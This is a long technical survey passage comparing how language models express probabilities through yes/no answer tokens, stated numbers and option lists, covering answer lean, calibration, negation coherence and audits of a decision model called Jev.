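Suppose a model concludes "yes" in seven out of ten runs and then gives "yes" a probability of 0.99, while in the other three it concludes "no" and gives "yes" 0.01. The average probability of "yes" is about 0.70, but any single run gives either 0.99 or 0.01.

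In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) tested how much information a single reading retains. Four models that accept images answered the same 1,000 yes/no questions about whether an object was in a picture. Singal measured how spread out the answer-token probabilities were and scored how well this spread separated wrong "yes" answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The version of Qwen3-VL-8B that answers directly scored 0.899. The version that reasons first scored 0.492, so its answer-token probabilities contained no useful information about which "yes" answers were wrong. But GLM-4.1V-9B, which also reasons first, scored 0.716, and InternVL3-8B, which reasoned on only half the questions, scored 0.675 overall. On a harder set of questions, the reasoning version of Qwen improved to 0.662.

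Reasoning therefore doesn't always destroy the information, and Singal attributes the difference between models to their training. The evidence is limited, because each score on the first set of questions rests on only 34 to 51 wrong "yes" answers and all the models are small. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found a similar tendency in models that accept images. Reasoning usually made their answers more accurate but made answer-token probabilities worse at indicating which answers were wrong.

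Averaging over many runs solves the problem in the invented example, but it may not help in practice. The runs may all reach the same answer, as they did for most of the models Foster tested with reasoning on.

### Answers favoured before the question

Even with a high answer mass and no reasoning, the probabilities can favour one answer before the model has any evidence. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed GPT-3 one positive and one negative film review, each with its label, then asked it to label the text "N/A". GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, when a neutral result would be 50%.

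They traced this lean to three causes. GPT-3 favoured labels that were common among the examples in the prompt, labels that came near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training data. The position of the examples could matter more than their number. After three positive examples followed by a negative one, nearly 90% of GPT-3's answers were "Negative".

A model that leans toward one answer can still have good information about the question. With one prompt for classifying reviews, "Positive" was the right answer mainly when its probability was above 0.68, and moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.68 gave an accuracy of 94%. The probabilities ranked the reviews well, but they were too high to use as estimates of how likely a review was to be positive.

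A weaker model can do as well by always giving the answer it leans towards as by reading the question. Holtzman and colleagues tested a small version of GPT-3 on yes/no questions about short passages. The model was right 58.5% of the time when it was given the passage and question. Always choosing the answer it favoured without seeing either was right 62.2% of the time.

A blank question may not measure the lean accurately, because no input is neutral for every task. *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that if both the question and the sentence to check against it are "N/A", the model may favour "entailment" because the two match.

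### Do models lean towards yes or no?

People tend to agree with whatever a survey question asserts. Braun tested whether models do the same, using nine tasks based on legal documents, seven of them in English. Each question had five versions. One offered two named options, such as "Valid" or "Void". The others asked for a yes or no: "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?", and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

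The table gives results for the 3,394 English questions, converted from Braun's counts. The first column of figures shows how often each model chose the second named option, which corresponds to "no" in the plain and "agree" versions.

| Model | Second option | "No" to plain question | "No" to "agree" | "No" to "disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 33% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 58% | 22% |
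| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 25% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 62% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 58% | 43% |

Every model rejected the first option more often when the question called for a yes or no. A human-like tendency to agree would have the opposite effect. Braun concludes that models are biased towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

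The counts support the first finding better than the second. Answering "no" to the "disagree" question means choosing the first option, but Braun compares how often models did this with how often they chose the second option. If a model is consistent, its rates of "no" answers to the "agree" and "disagree" questions should add up to 100%. They add up to about 100% for GPT-4o but only 70% to 80% for the other four models, so those four answered "yes" too often on this pair of questions.

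Even the increase in "no" on the plain question might instead be due to option order. The version with named options generally listed the "yes" option first, so a preference for the first option would have inflated its share of the answers. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) notes that the verdict, the word and the printed position all coincide in a yes/no answer. Separating them takes a different kind of experiment.

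Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, avoided the comparison with named options by using sets of questions with equally many correct "yes" and "no" answers. They measured the lean directly:

lean = (number of "yes" answers − number of "no" answers) / number of questions

One study tested 16 models from four families (Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo) on two sets of yes/no questions. One set tested general knowledge, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. The other gave a sentence of context, such as "Chao is making Yan's job easier", and asked whether Chao was helping Yan. When the prompt had no instructions or examples, all four families leaned towards "yes" on the general-knowledge questions, but three leaned towards "no" on the questions with context. The MPT models also switched from "yes" to "no" on the general-knowledge questions when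 the prompt included an instruction and two examples.

On average, post-training reduced the lean by 0.04 to 0.17, depending on the questions and prompt. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested 12 newer models on four sets of yes/no questions, with two examples in the prompt, and found a moderate lean towards "no" across all of them. On one balanced set of reading-comprehension questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer 91% of the time before post-training and 63% after.

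Hasan and colleagues found that some current models lean toward "yes" and others toward "no". Their 14,320 prompts test simple reasoning about words such as "probably". Given that Savir is probably going to be at a party, one prompt asks if it is true that Savir might be there (the answer is "yes"), and another asks if it is certain that Savir will be there (the answer is "no"). The researchers turned reasoning off or set it as low as each model allowed.

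They measure lean as accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct minus accuracy on questions where "no" is correct. It is +1 for a model that always answers "yes" and −1 for one that always answers "no". The table gives accuracy on questions without negation, then the lean on all questions.

| Model | Accuracy when "yes" is correct | Accuracy when "no" is correct | Lean, including negated questions |
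|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7% | 3.0% | +0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 95.3% | 34.9% | +0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 64.8% | +0.10 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 98.0% | −0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% | −0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 67.1% | 88.7% | −0.34 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 45.0% | 99.3% | −0.66 |

Only nine of the 29 models did better than chance on both kinds of question. But the overall score can be misleading for the stronger models. Gemma 4 31B and Claude Opus 4.7 show almost no lean on questions without negation, so their negative scores come from negated questions, such as "Is it false that...?" A gap in accuracy on those questions may reflect difficulty with the logic rather than a lean towards "yes" or "no".

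The form of the negation also had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 said "yes" to 23.5% of questions that used "incorrect" or "invalid", but to 84.5% of those that used "not correct" or "not valid". Hasan and colleagues note that the form with "not" is ambiguous. In ordinary English, someone who says "yes" to "Is it not correct that...?" often means it is correct. An evaluator who wants to reverse a question's meaning should therefore avoid the form with "not".

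The direction of the lean differs across these studies, but the results don't contradict each other, partly because the studies measured different things. Braun compared yes/no questions with named options, Bhatt and Ivanova counted answers on balanced sets, and Hasan and colleagues compared accuracies. More importantly, the lean depends on the combination of model, prompt and questions. Bhatt and Ivanova's results show this most clearly, since the direction of the lean changed with the questions even for the same models. In their later study, a correction worked out for one prompt kept most of its benefit with another prompt in only about 10% of cases.

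The size of the lean also depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose a prompt lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 1. A probability of 0.60 falls to 0.36, which changes the answer to "no", but a probability of 0.99 only falls to 0.97. The same shift would therefore produce many extra "no" answers on hard questions and almost none on easy ones. This fits the results of Hasan and colleagues, whose models' average lean, ignoring direction, was 0.62 on the hardest type of inference and 0.46 on the easiest.

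None of these questions is about how likely a future event is. The results show that a model can lean toward yes or no and that the lean can change direction, but an evaluator who wants to know its size for a set of forecasts has to measure it on questions similar to those in the set.

### When the prompt gives the odds

It is usually hard to say what probability a model should give, so Lovering and colleagues put the correct odds in the prompt. In one example, someone draws a marble from a bag with 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model completes the sentence with a colour. The correct probability of red is about 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

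They tested 12 model families and versions on 165,000 prompts of this kind, and told the post-trained models to match the odds. No model did well, and a simple rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous colour came closer to the correct probabilities than any of them. Post-training raised the answer mass but also concentrated it too heavily on one colour.

A model that always names the likelier colour would also put nearly all the probability on red, so that result alone doesn't show that GPT-4o misjudged the odds. Such a habit doesn't explain the effects of order and wording as easily. When the prompt listed purple first and white second, GPT-4o mini favoured purple for all 100 pairs of numbers, including those with more white marbles. When white came first, it tended to choose the more numerous colour. Llama 3.1 8B often favoured the colour listed second.

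The models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and later results suggest that such effects may now matter mainly when the odds are close to even. *Failure to Mix* (2025) tested models on choosing between two words with set probabilities. On average, they chose one of the words 75.5% of the time when it came first and 62.6% when it came second. But when the instructions set its probability at 49%, just one point below even, they never chose it, even when it came first. That small difference in the odds outweighed the effects of both the word and its position.

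## The same question asked as a number and as a yes or no

Measuring how far a model's stated numbers differ from its yes/no answers requires asking it the same question in both formats. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) did this in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, using ratings of approval and sentiment rather than probabilities of events. Other researchers have compared the formats on factual questions, games of chance and customers' purchases.

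### Ratings and forced choices

Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature 0. In each prompt, they described a person's age, education, political views and other details, and told the model to answer as that person would. They used the same profiles in every format.

One task used 210 statements about values, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The model either rated its support from 0 ("completely oppose") to 10 ("completely support") or answered yes for support or no for opposition. The other task used 213 news headlines, which the model either rated from 1 ("very negative") to 6 ("very positive") or labeled positive or negative.

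To compare the formats, Lu and colleagues turned every rating into a choice. Ratings above the middle of the scale counted as support or as positive, and ratings below it as the opposite. A rating of exactly 5 out of 10 went to one side at random. If the format made no difference, the shares in each half of this table would match:

| Task | Format | Share supporting or positive |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | Scale from 0 to 10 | 74.5% |
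| Statements | Yes = support, no = oppose | 60.7% |
| Statements | 1 = support, 0 = oppose | 65.7% |
| Statements | 0 = support, 1 = oppose | 58.7% |
| Headlines | Scale from 1 to 6 | 39.9% |
| Headlines | K and L, with meanings swapped in half the trials | 24.6% |
| Headlines | "Is this headline positive?" | 23.2% |
| Headlines | "Is this headline negative?" (no = positive) | 59.3% |

Support was 13.8 points lower with yes/no answers than on the scale, and positive judgments were 15.3 points lower with the neutral letters.

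### What the labels can explain

Support still fell when digits replaced the words "yes" and "no", so a bias toward the word "no" can't explain the fall. A bias toward one digit can't explain it either, because it would raise support in one version and lower it in the other. Averaging the two versions cancels that bias and gives 62.2%, which is 12.3 points below the result on the scale.

The difference between the two digit versions may come from the order of the options. Both prompts explained the option labeled 0 first, which was "oppose" in one version and "support" in the other. The models may therefore have been biased toward either the digit 1 or the option explained last, and averaging the two versions cancels both biases.

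The letters K and L serve the same purpose for headlines. They have no obvious connection with approval, and swapping their meanings cancels any bias toward one letter. The fall from 39.9% to 24.6% therefore can't come from a bias toward "no". It could still come partly from word order, because "positive" always came before "negative" in the prompt.

The words did matter when the question was about negativity. The models answered "yes" to "Is this headline positive?" 23.2% of the time and to "Is this headline negative?" 40.7% of the time. The prompt allowed only these two judgments, so the shares should sum to 100%, but they sum to 63.9%. Compared with the K/L version, the fitted pull towards "no" was 2.47 in log-odds for the question about negativity and 0.17, which could be chance, for the question about positivity. For a bland headline, "no" may be a reasonable answer to both questions,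 even though the prompt defined "no" as the opposite judgment.

### The size of the shift

Lu and colleagues also estimated how much less the models supported a statement than their ratings implied. Leaving out the noise term, their equation for the statements is:

log-odds(support) = slope × standardised rating + shift + label effects

Here "support" is the share of simulated respondents who choose it in a forced choice. The standardised rating is the statement's average rating minus the middle of the scale, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. It is zero for a statement with an average rating of 5 out of 10, so the slope drops out. The estimated shift across the five models was −1.015. With the label effects also at zero, this gives:

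P(support) = 1 / (1 + e^1.015) = 0.27

Without a shift, the result would be 50%. The 95% interval for the shift runs from −1.736 to −0.359, which corresponds to support between 15% and 41%, so the direction of the shift is much clearer than its size. Adding the estimated effect of yes/no labels, −0.176, lowers the central estimate from 27% to 23%, but that effect could be zero.

The rating at which half the answers support the statement depends on the slope as well as the shift. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, that rating would be 6.3 with a slope of 2 and 5.5 with a slope of 5.

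Averaging the ratings also complicates the estimate. If six simulated respondents rate a statement 3 and four rate it 8, the average is 5, but a consistent model would show 40% support in the forced choice. Uneven ratings can therefore make support appear to rise or fall between formats even when the format has no effect. This problem doesn't affect the fall from 74.5% to 60.7%, because Lu and colleagues classified each rating before averaging.

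### Whether the middle of the scale is neutral

Both results depend on treating 5 out of 10 as the dividing line between support and opposition. A model might instead use 6 for statements it neither likes nor dislikes. If 14% of the ratings were sixes, counting them as opposition would lower support on the scale to about 60%, and the difference from the yes/no format would disappear. The yes/no answers would then be accurate, and the evaluator would have misread the scale.

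The headline scale has no middle number, so even a neutral headline has to get a 3 or a 4. Eight people had also rated every headline, on a scale from 1 to 7. The models' ratings showed no systematic lean compared with these human ratings, but their forced choices leaned towards "negative" (−0.885 in log-odds, 95% interval −1.735 to −0.023). This suggests that the forced choice was the less accurate format, although the people only used a scale. If they too would call a lukewarm headline negative when they had to choose, the models' lean would match human behaviour.

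The experiment provides little evidence about the probability of events. A rating of 7 out of 10 measures how strongly someone supports a statement, and someone who gives that rating may say "yes" every time rather than 70% of the time. The 27% describes how answers vary across simulated people, so it isn't an answer-token probability. The experiment suggests that switching formats may move the point at which an answer flips, but it doesn't justify adding 1.015 to the log-odds of a forecast to correct it.

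### A survey in which people said yes more often

People can shift in the opposite direction. Rivera-Garrido, Ramos-Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous and binary sets of responses differ in the field*, surveyed 360 households in Honduras about menstruation and reproductive rights. Each household answered 30 questions in one of two randomly assigned formats, yes/no or a slider from 0 to 10, where 0 meant "completely sure it will not happen" and 10 meant "completely sure it will happen". This slider is closer to a probability scale than the ratings of support that Lu and colleagues used.

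The researchers split the slider answers at 5 to compare them with the yes/no answers. The yes/no group said "yes" to 2.3 more of the 30 questions than the slider group, or about 13% more. The difference was statistically significant for ten questions, and in all ten the yes/no format produced more agreement. The gap was especially large for questions containing words such as "no" or "not", where the yes/no group agreed about 37% more often. Excluding people who set the slider to exactly 5 did not change the overall result.

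Rivera-Garrido and colleagues connect the increase with people's tendency to agree, the same tendency Braun looked for in models. The interviews were face to face, which may have strengthened it. The researchers did not know the true answers, so they could not tell which format was more accurate. Most respondents were women and the subject was sensitive, so the size of the effect may differ for other groups and subjects.

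The contrast with the language models fits Braun's finding that models don't share this tendency, but the people and the models answered different questions. A direct test would give both groups the same statements in both formats.

### Confidence in factual answers

Factual questions have correct answers, so researchers can check which format gives better probabilities. Most of these experiments measure the probability a model gives that its own answer is correct. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude models and Llama 2 70B on trivia, school science and common misconceptions.

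Tian and colleagues could not see the token probabilities of many of these models, so they estimated them from ten runs. The model's probability in their paper is therefore an answer frequency, the share of runs that gave the most common answer. They also showed ChatGPT one of its own answers and had it choose between "true" and "false", again estimating the probability from repeated runs. The table compares the calibration error of these two frequencies with that of the probability ChatGPT stated. A lower error is better.

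| Questions | Frequency of the answer | Frequency of "true" | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.140 | 0.164 | 0.068 |
| School science | 0.256 | 0.312 | 0.234 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.451 | 0.470 | 0.389 |

The stated probability was best calibrated on all three sets, and the forced choice was worst. But the stated probability was not best for every model. On the science questions, Claude 1's error was 0.265 for its stated probability and 0.216 for its answer frequency.

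Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, reviewed later work and reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with this one. They report that a model's token probabilities usually separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than its stated confidence does. They interpret this as a difference between what a model represents internally and what it expresses.

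The two findings are compatible because calibration and separation are different properties. A model that states 90% for every right answer and 80% for every wrong one separates them perfectly but is badly calibrated. In the experiment by Tian and colleagues, GPT-4's stated probability on trivia had a lower calibration error than its answer frequency (0.024 against 0.078), but the frequency was slightly better at picking out the answers most likely to be right.

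The prompt can also change which measure looks better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and varied only the text before the answer when measuring the answer's token probabilities. The paper scored each measure on how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across five open models and four sets of questions, stated confidence scored 0.70. Token probabilities scored 0.57 after a bare question but 0.76 after the prompt that had produced the answer and its stated confidence.

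Most of the change came from the instruction. The bare prompt did not ask for only a short guess, so much of the probability could go to other ways of replying. When the models chose a lettered option, which is closer to a yes/no question, the change in prompt mattered much less and never changed which measure separated answers better. An evaluator comparing formats should therefore read the token probabilities under the prompt that will be used in practice.

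Newer results disagree about how good stated numbers are:

- *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. One of the models was the small Gemma 3 4B, which was right only 15.7% of the time.
- Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on difficult multiple-choice questions. Hedging words such as "probably", scored by another model, beat both stated numbers and token probabilities.

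Tao and colleagues used a token measure that averages over every token in the reply, including the explanation. A fluent explanation can score highly even when the model's probability is split between the options, so their result doesn't show that hedging words work better than the probability of the answer token.

Stated confidence also reflects more than the token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* examined the internal activity of a Gemma model just after it had written an answer. That activity explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what the token probabilities could explain. The two formats can draw on different information, so no single correction will always convert one into the other.

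### Describing the odds and naming an outcome

*Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of asking a model about the same dice or coins, for which the correct probability is known. One was a multiple-choice question, such as how likely two dice are to sum to 7. The other was an unfinished sentence that stopped just before the sum, and the researchers read the probabilities the model gave to the possible next tokens.

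The study tested ten open models on about 1,300 scenarios. It checked whether each model chose the correct probability in a multiple-choice question and whether it favoured the most likely outcome when completing a sentence. A model that always names the most likely outcome would pass the sentence test, so the test is fair to such a model. The models usually answered the multiple-choice questions correctly but often favoured an unlikely outcome in the sentence. They completed sentences less accurately when the prompt mentioned an earlier coin flip, or gave a clue about a die roll that still left several results possible.

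In one example, Llama 3.3 70B received statistics about the mental health of hospital workers. Among those on surgical wards, 8% had burnout and 13% had anxiety. Among the rest, 16% had burnout and 10% had anxiety. Surgical wards employed 18% of the workers, so for a worker whose ward is unknown:

P(burnout) = 0.18 × 8% + 0.82 × 16% = 14.6%

P(anxiety) = 0.18 × 13% + 0.82 × 10% = 10.5%

When asked how likely anxiety was, the model put a probability of 99.96% on the correct option, "11%". When it had to complete a sentence naming the worker's most likely condition, it put 99.08% on "anxiety", although burnout was more likely. The model chose the wrong condition, but near-certainty is appropriate for this sentence because only the most likely condition completes it correctly.

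Completing the sentence is harder than answering the multiple-choice question. The multiple-choice question names the condition and lists the correct number, so the model has to evaluate only one condition. To complete the sentence, it has to work out and compare the probabilities of all the conditions before writing the next word. Part of the gap may therefore arise because the model hasn't done this calculation, not because it expresses the same probability differently in the two tasks.

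Calculation can't explain the results for equally likely options. When the prompt described two options, A and B, as equally likely, the ten models gave A between 72% and 99%. With six equal options, where each should get 17%, Gemma 3 27B still gave A 79%. The answer mass was usually high, but for Mistral Small it averaged only about 0.75 on the health questions. Mondal and colleagues found that this model often began the diagnosis with bold formatting, so its next token was a formatting symbol.

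### Predictions about real customers

Few experiments compare the formats on events with recorded outcomes. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) collects both a stated likelihood and a token-based confidence for yes/no forecasts. But its token measure averages the probabilities of the tokens in the model's answer, so a confident "no" scores as high as a confident "yes". An evaluator can't use that score directly as the probability of the event.

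In *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026) gave models a customer's purchase history and details of an offer, and asked whether the customer would act on the offer, for example by redeeming a coupon. They measured the answer-token probability of "yes", and separately asked for a likelihood from 0 to 100 before the model gave any verdict. Most of the models were versions of Qwen3.5-27B that the researchers had trained further on shopping data or simulated customers.

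The two formats ranked customers about equally well, but their probabilities could differ greatly. Asking for a number improved the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, from 0.47 to 0.15. A score of 0.47 is very poor, since giving 50% every time scores 0.25. Although 0.15 is much better, it is still modest for rare events. In one task, where 14% of customers redeemed the coupon, giving 14% every time would score 0.12.

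The improvement appeared only when the rate of "yes" outcomes resembled the rates in the training data, and stated numbers did worse than answer-token probabilities when those probabilities were already well calibrated. An evaluator could use either format to decide which customers to contact first, but has to check both against past outcomes to estimate how many will redeem the coupon.

Kraisingkorn and colleagues also had the models write a short rationale before the forced choice. This made the ranking worse in 12 of 13 comparisons, especially for models with extra training. GPT-5.5 gave numbers in both versions because its token probabilities were unavailable, and the effect on it was small. It scored 0.824 with the number first and 0.810 with the rationale first, where 0.5 is again chance.

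## Yes-probability questions and option lists in decision models

Decision models return probabilities directly, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a readout. TypeSafe released its first decision model, Jev, in September 2026. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), presents Jev as the first of a new class of models "built to make fast, structured decisions that software can use directly".

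Jev reads a text together with one or more questions about it. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, describes three types of question:

- A yes/no question returns one number, the probability of "yes". TypeSafe calls this type "noul", short for Bernoulli.
- An option-list question returns a probability for every listed option.
- A rating question returns a position on a scale whose levels the user describes.

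Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) shows Jev's answers about one support ticket, in which a customer's payouts keep failing and two contractors are due to be paid by Friday. Given a list of four teams that could handle the ticket, Jev gave "billing" a probability of 0.97. It gave "yes" a probability of 0.89 when asked whether the customer needs a reply today, and 0.07 when asked whether the customer is requesting a refund.

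TypeSafe trains Jev to be calibrated, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*. But a calibrated model can still give the same event different probabilities when the question's format changes, as Kato's weather example showed.

### Absolute and relative probabilities

Li and colleagues report that TypeSafe's documentation calls a yes/no question absolute and an option-list question relative to its options. A yes-probability concerns a single statement, regardless of what else may be true, while an option probability measures how likely an option is to be the right one among those listed.

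Suppose the failed payout is both a billing problem and a technical fault. A model could reasonably give "yes" a probability of 0.9 when asked whether the ticket concerns billing and 0.7 when asked whether it concerns a fault. If the model instead has to choose from a list of teams, the probabilities across the list must sum to 1, so at least one of these two must be lower.

A list also can't show that all its options are wrong. *Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing the correct team from the list for 54 support tickets. Jev's average confidence in its top choice was still 0.89, compared with 0.99 when the correct team was on the list. When the list included "none of the above", Jev chose it for only 56% of these tickets.

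The two formats should give the same probability when exactly one option must be right and the question makes this clear. Li and colleagues tested this case.

### Ten linked questions about each item

Li and colleagues used 160 items, each with three possible labels. In 100 items, the task was to decide whether, given a first sentence, a second must be true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or must be false (contradiction). In the other 60, the task was to decide whether passages from a medical study supported a yes, no or maybe answer to its research question. Every question included a statement that exactly one label applies.

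They asked Jev ten questions about each item, each in a separate request:

- Three asked about one label, such as "Is it true that the label is neutral?"
- Three asked about its negation, such as "Is it true that the label is not neutral?"
- Three described the same event without "not", such as "Is it true that the label is either entailment or contradiction?"
- One listed all three labels and asked which applies.

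Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, was given the same questions with reasoning turned off, and its answer-token probabilities were recorded. For the questions about one label and their negations, Qwen was also asked to state probabilities.

| Check | Coherent value | Jev | Qwen, answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the yes/no and option-list probabilities of a label | 0 | 0.091 | 0.131 |
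| The same gap after rescaling the three yes-probabilities to sum to one | 0 | 0.096 | 0.085 |
| Average sum of the three yes-probabilities | 1 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| Average amount by which a negation pair misses one | 0 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| Average gap between "not X" and "either Y or Z" | 0 | 0.060 | 0.106 |

When Qwen stated probabilities for a question and its negation, their sum differed from 1 by an average of 0.122. This error was much smaller than the one from its answer-token probabilities, but about twice as large as Jev's. Random variation explains little of Jev's error. Identical requests gave slightly different answers, but this variation alone would produce an average error of only 0.013.

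### Working through one item

One of the items has this premise: routine screening will require emergency staff to feel responsible for addressing substance abuse. The hypothesis is that routine screening has no impact on preventing substance abuse. Of 100 people who labelled the pair, 60 chose contradiction, 37 neutral and 3 entailment. The probabilities below are invented to match Jev's average results:

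| Label | Yes/no question | Yes/no, rescaled | Option list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Neutral | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Contradiction | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Total | 1.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The yes/no probabilities differ from the option-list probabilities by 0.06, 0.15 and 0.07, an average of about 0.09. Rescaling divides each yes-probability by 1.14. This brings the probabilities for the first two labels closer to their option-list values but moves the one for contradiction further away, so the average gap remains about 0.09.

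Rescaling can't close the gap because it doesn't change the ratios between labels, and these differ between the two formats. Neutral is about three quarters as likely as contradiction in the yes/no format, but less than half as likely in the option list. Li and colleagues conclude that the two formats carry different information. Rescaling did help for Qwen, but about two thirds of the gap remained.

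The difference could change a decision. A system that flags an item when the probability of contradiction is above 0.60 would flag this one with the option list but not with the yes/no question.

### Where the errors come from

Since exactly one of the three labels applies, the three questions about single labels must have an average probability of 1/3. The negated questions and the "either" questions must each average 2/3. These averages don't depend on which label is correct, so they reveal errors without any answer key:

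| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, answer tokens | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The label is X" | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| "The label is not X" | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| "The label is either Y or Z" | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | not asked |

Jev's main error is giving too much probability to single labels, by 0.047 per label, or 0.14 over three labels. This is also a calibration error, because only a third of these statements are true. An option list avoids the excess because its probabilities always sum to one, but it can still put the probability on the wrong label.

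Qwen's answer-token probabilities are too low for all three kinds of question, especially for those with a coherent average of 2/3. The word "not" can't be the main cause, since the "either" questions have the largest shortfall. A general lean towards "no" could be part of the explanation, since it would produce a similar pattern. For example, lowering the log-odds by 2 reduces a probability of 0.90 to 0.55 but a probability of 0.10 only to 0.01. A uniform lean can't fully explain why the average miss on negation pairs was 0.477 for entailment and only 0.105 for contradiction.

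For entailment, Qwen gave an average probability of 0.11 to "the label is entailment" and 0.42 to "the label is not entailment". These sum to 0.53, but the probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to 1.

Qwen's stated probabilities err in the opposite direction. The probabilities it states for a statement and its negation sum to 1.05 on average, while those read from its answer tokens sum to 0.74. With stated probabilities, Qwen accepted both the statement and its negation in 47 of 480 pairs and rejected both in 10. With answer tokens, it accepted both in 4 pairs and rejected both in 196. Much of the incoherence therefore depends on how the probabilities are obtained, since the model and the statements were the same.

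The stated probabilities also show the rounding described earlier. Qwen used only eight different values in 960 answers, and 70% of those answers were either 0.05 or 0.95. Since these two values sum to one, rounding probably helps explain why only 12% of Qwen's stated pairs missed a sum of one by more than 0.1, compared with 19% of Jev's. Qwen's misses tended to be much larger than Jev's, however.

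A model that gives probabilities near 0 or 1 has less room to be incoherent, so Li and colleagues also compared 253 pairs for which Jev gave the first statement a probability similar to the one from Qwen's answer tokens. Jev missed by 0.028 on these pairs and Qwen by 0.257. Jev's misses averaged 0.142 when the first probability was between 0.3 and 0.7, but 0.018 when it was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. If a decision threshold is near the middle of the scale, Jev's errors are therefore largest where they are most likely to change the decision.

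The experiment used one wording for each kind of question, so some of the differences may reflect sensitivity to wording in general. Its results for Qwen may not apply to other language models. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for two complementary events summed to almost exactly one.

### Other comparisons of the two formats

Li and colleagues also cite several earlier audits of Jev. One found an average difference of 0.125 in probability between yes/no questions and two-option lists. Another found a difference of 0.055 on 48 tasks in which Jev acted as a judge. A third found that on topic classification, the probabilities for a question and its negation added up to a total that differed from one by only 0.016, no more than the change caused by a paraphrase.

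A list containing only an answer and its opposite covers every possibility, so the absolute and relative probabilities should be equal. Given the result of 0.125, the format itself must have affected the answers.

The effect may be small when the answer is obvious. Sharma and colleagues asked Jev and five open-weight models whether the customer was angry in each of 500 support tickets, once as a yes/no question and once as a choice between "yes" and "no". None of Jev's answers changed, although its probabilities shifted more than those of the open-weight models.

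According to Li and colleagues, TypeSafe advises users not to reuse a threshold tuned on one format for another. Reusing a threshold between two yes/no questions can also cause errors. Sharma and colleagues chose a threshold using the question about anger and applied it to a question about phishing emails. Jev's accuracy did not fall, but accuracy fell by 24 points for Kev-0.8B, a small open-weight decision model.

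### Adding options to the list

The probability of an option also depends on what else is on the list. In a preregistered study with 299,463 calls to Jev, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, measured this dependence. They used messages to a bank, requests to a virtual assistant and news articles. For each text, they identified the correct label, A, and the wrong label that Jev considered most likely, B. They then compared Jev's answers to a list of A and B with its answers after they added a third option:

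L = ln[P(A) / P(B)]

Adding a third option that is neither correct nor a strong rival should leave *L* unchanged. If A has a probability of 0.70 and B has 0.30, and the new option gets 0.10, then A should fall to 0.63 and B to 0.27, which keeps the ratio between them the same.

Every kind of added option moved *L* by more than random variation could explain. For the bank and assistant texts, the typical shift was between 0.20 and 0.52, compared with run-to-run noise of 0.15 to 0.17. Even adding an unrelated news topic that received almost no probability moved *L* by at least 0.20. A shift of 0.3 would change a probability of 0.70 to about 0.63 or 0.76.

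These figures come from the quarter of texts for which Jev gave each label a probability of at least 0.05. Adding one option rarely changed Jev's top choice. Across all the bank messages, the top choice changed for 15% when the new option was a paraphrase of B, and for 5% to 6% when it was not.

Option probabilities are hard to compare across lists. When a paraphrase of the wrong answer was added, the average probability of the correct answer barely changed, falling from 0.656 to 0.640. The original wording of the wrong answer fell from 0.344 to 0.236, while the paraphrase received 0.124. An evaluator who looked only at the original wording would think the wrong answer had become much less likely, even though most of the lost probability had moved to the paraphrase.

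Longer lists caused larger shifts. With unrelated options added, the typical shift reached 0.68 for 32 options and 1.02 for 255. Accuracy fell from 0.853 with two options to 0.814 with 255.

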